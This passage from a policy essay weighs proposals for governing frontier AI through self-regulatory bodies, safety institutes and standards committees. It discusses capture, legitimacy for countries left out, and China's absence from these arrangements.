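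So the path probably works for frontier AI when the second group has little at stake, as with vocabulary, incident reports or a general procedure for running an evaluation. A national delegation that wanted a different threshold would reopen the question at the second step and lose the time saved at the first. For particular test sets, the second step is a mistake even if everyone agrees, because a test that stays informative for 14 months would be out of date before the 15 months were up.

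Latecomers also have much less influence than if they had helped write the first draft. They get a vote, but a finished text is hard to change, as delegates found when they had five days to amend Office Open XML.

### Capture

Companies would write many of these rules for themselves. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites the newspaper's earlier criticism that self-regulatory bodies are opaque and unaccountable, a kind of "administrative state inside the administrative state". Under the accord, the developer also hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient.

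The Washington Examiner piece still supports the plan, arguing that federal rulemaking can't keep up with frontier AI. The stronger reply is that formal standards committees are also subject to capture. People from large companies have more time for committee work than anyone else, and at CEN and CENELEC the public can't find out who committee members work for. A self-regulator that published its membership and rules might be easier to criticise.

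Still, the reply is only partly convincing, because a club of three lacks the opponents who can block a text that suits one company in a formal committee. The concern about entry barriers is serious for the same reason. If the authority's founders decide which models need assessment and how much it costs, a small developer could face fees set for a company a hundred times its size.

Putting the government in charge would help, but Morgan, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional. A federal appeals court gave that argument some support in November 2024, when it held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body without government backing would avoid the constitutional problem, but nobody would have to obey it. The sensible middle course is for a public agency to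 approve the rules and hear appeals, which is close to what the three companies first asked for. Fortune (2026) reported momentum behind that version in July, but it was gone by September.

### Legitimacy

Small groups make rules that affect people who had no say in them. The FSB tries to reduce this problem by consulting about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups, and Kenya's membership in the institutes' network gives at least one African government a seat. These are modest steps, and well over a hundred countries belong to none of the bodies in the table.

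Defenders of small groups can point out that a country outside them keeps the legal right to ignore the result, which it would not have under a treaty. But in practice, a country with no testing laboratory of its own will rely on whatever the ten institutes publish, and a developer that has built its procedures around the EU code is unlikely to build a second set for Ghana or Peru.

Worldwide committees may not serve those countries any better, though. Only 45 countries take part in SC 42, and each needs engineers to send. A small group that publishes its drafts, takes comments from anyone and explains why it rejects them could include a poor country more effectively than a committee seat it cannot afford to fill. The 21 countries' statement points to another remedy that does not depend on the voting rule, which is to give every region access to trusted evaluation and scientific expertise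 so that governments can at least judge the rules they live under.

### China's absence

Of these arrangements, China takes part only in the FSB. Chinese developers may sign the EU code, but none had by January 2026. In the same July week that support grew for an American self-regulator, Fortune reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had "shocked the world" with a new model, Kimi K3, and that Xi Jinping had signalled continued support for open-source AI. The Standards Authority's rules would not apply to a model like that, which anyone can download. Some opponents of regulation add that American rules would only help Chinese companies catch up.

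The objection is weaker than it looks for the next year or two. The American companies signing these agreements make the most capable models, which will presumably be the first to cross a dangerous threshold. Rules for these companies therefore reduce the most immediate risk, and incident reporting or a proper audit takes away very little of such a large company's lead. American developers also cannot credibly ask Beijing to restrain Chinese companies while they have no rules of their own.

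The objection gets stronger as the gap closes, or if the danger lies in any capable model and not just the best one. China would then have to accept a text it had no part in writing, and it has fewer reasons to accept an American company's text than a bank had to accept the 1988 capital rule. Bringing China in would be easier while the methods are still open. The institutes could invite China's counterpart to join a single test exercise without making it a member, since their joint tests never needed everyone's consent. A future Technology Stability Board could offer what the FSB did, a seat and a later date for compliance. Extra time is a small concession in banking but would be a large one for frontier AI, because six years is longer than the time between GPT-4 and today's models.
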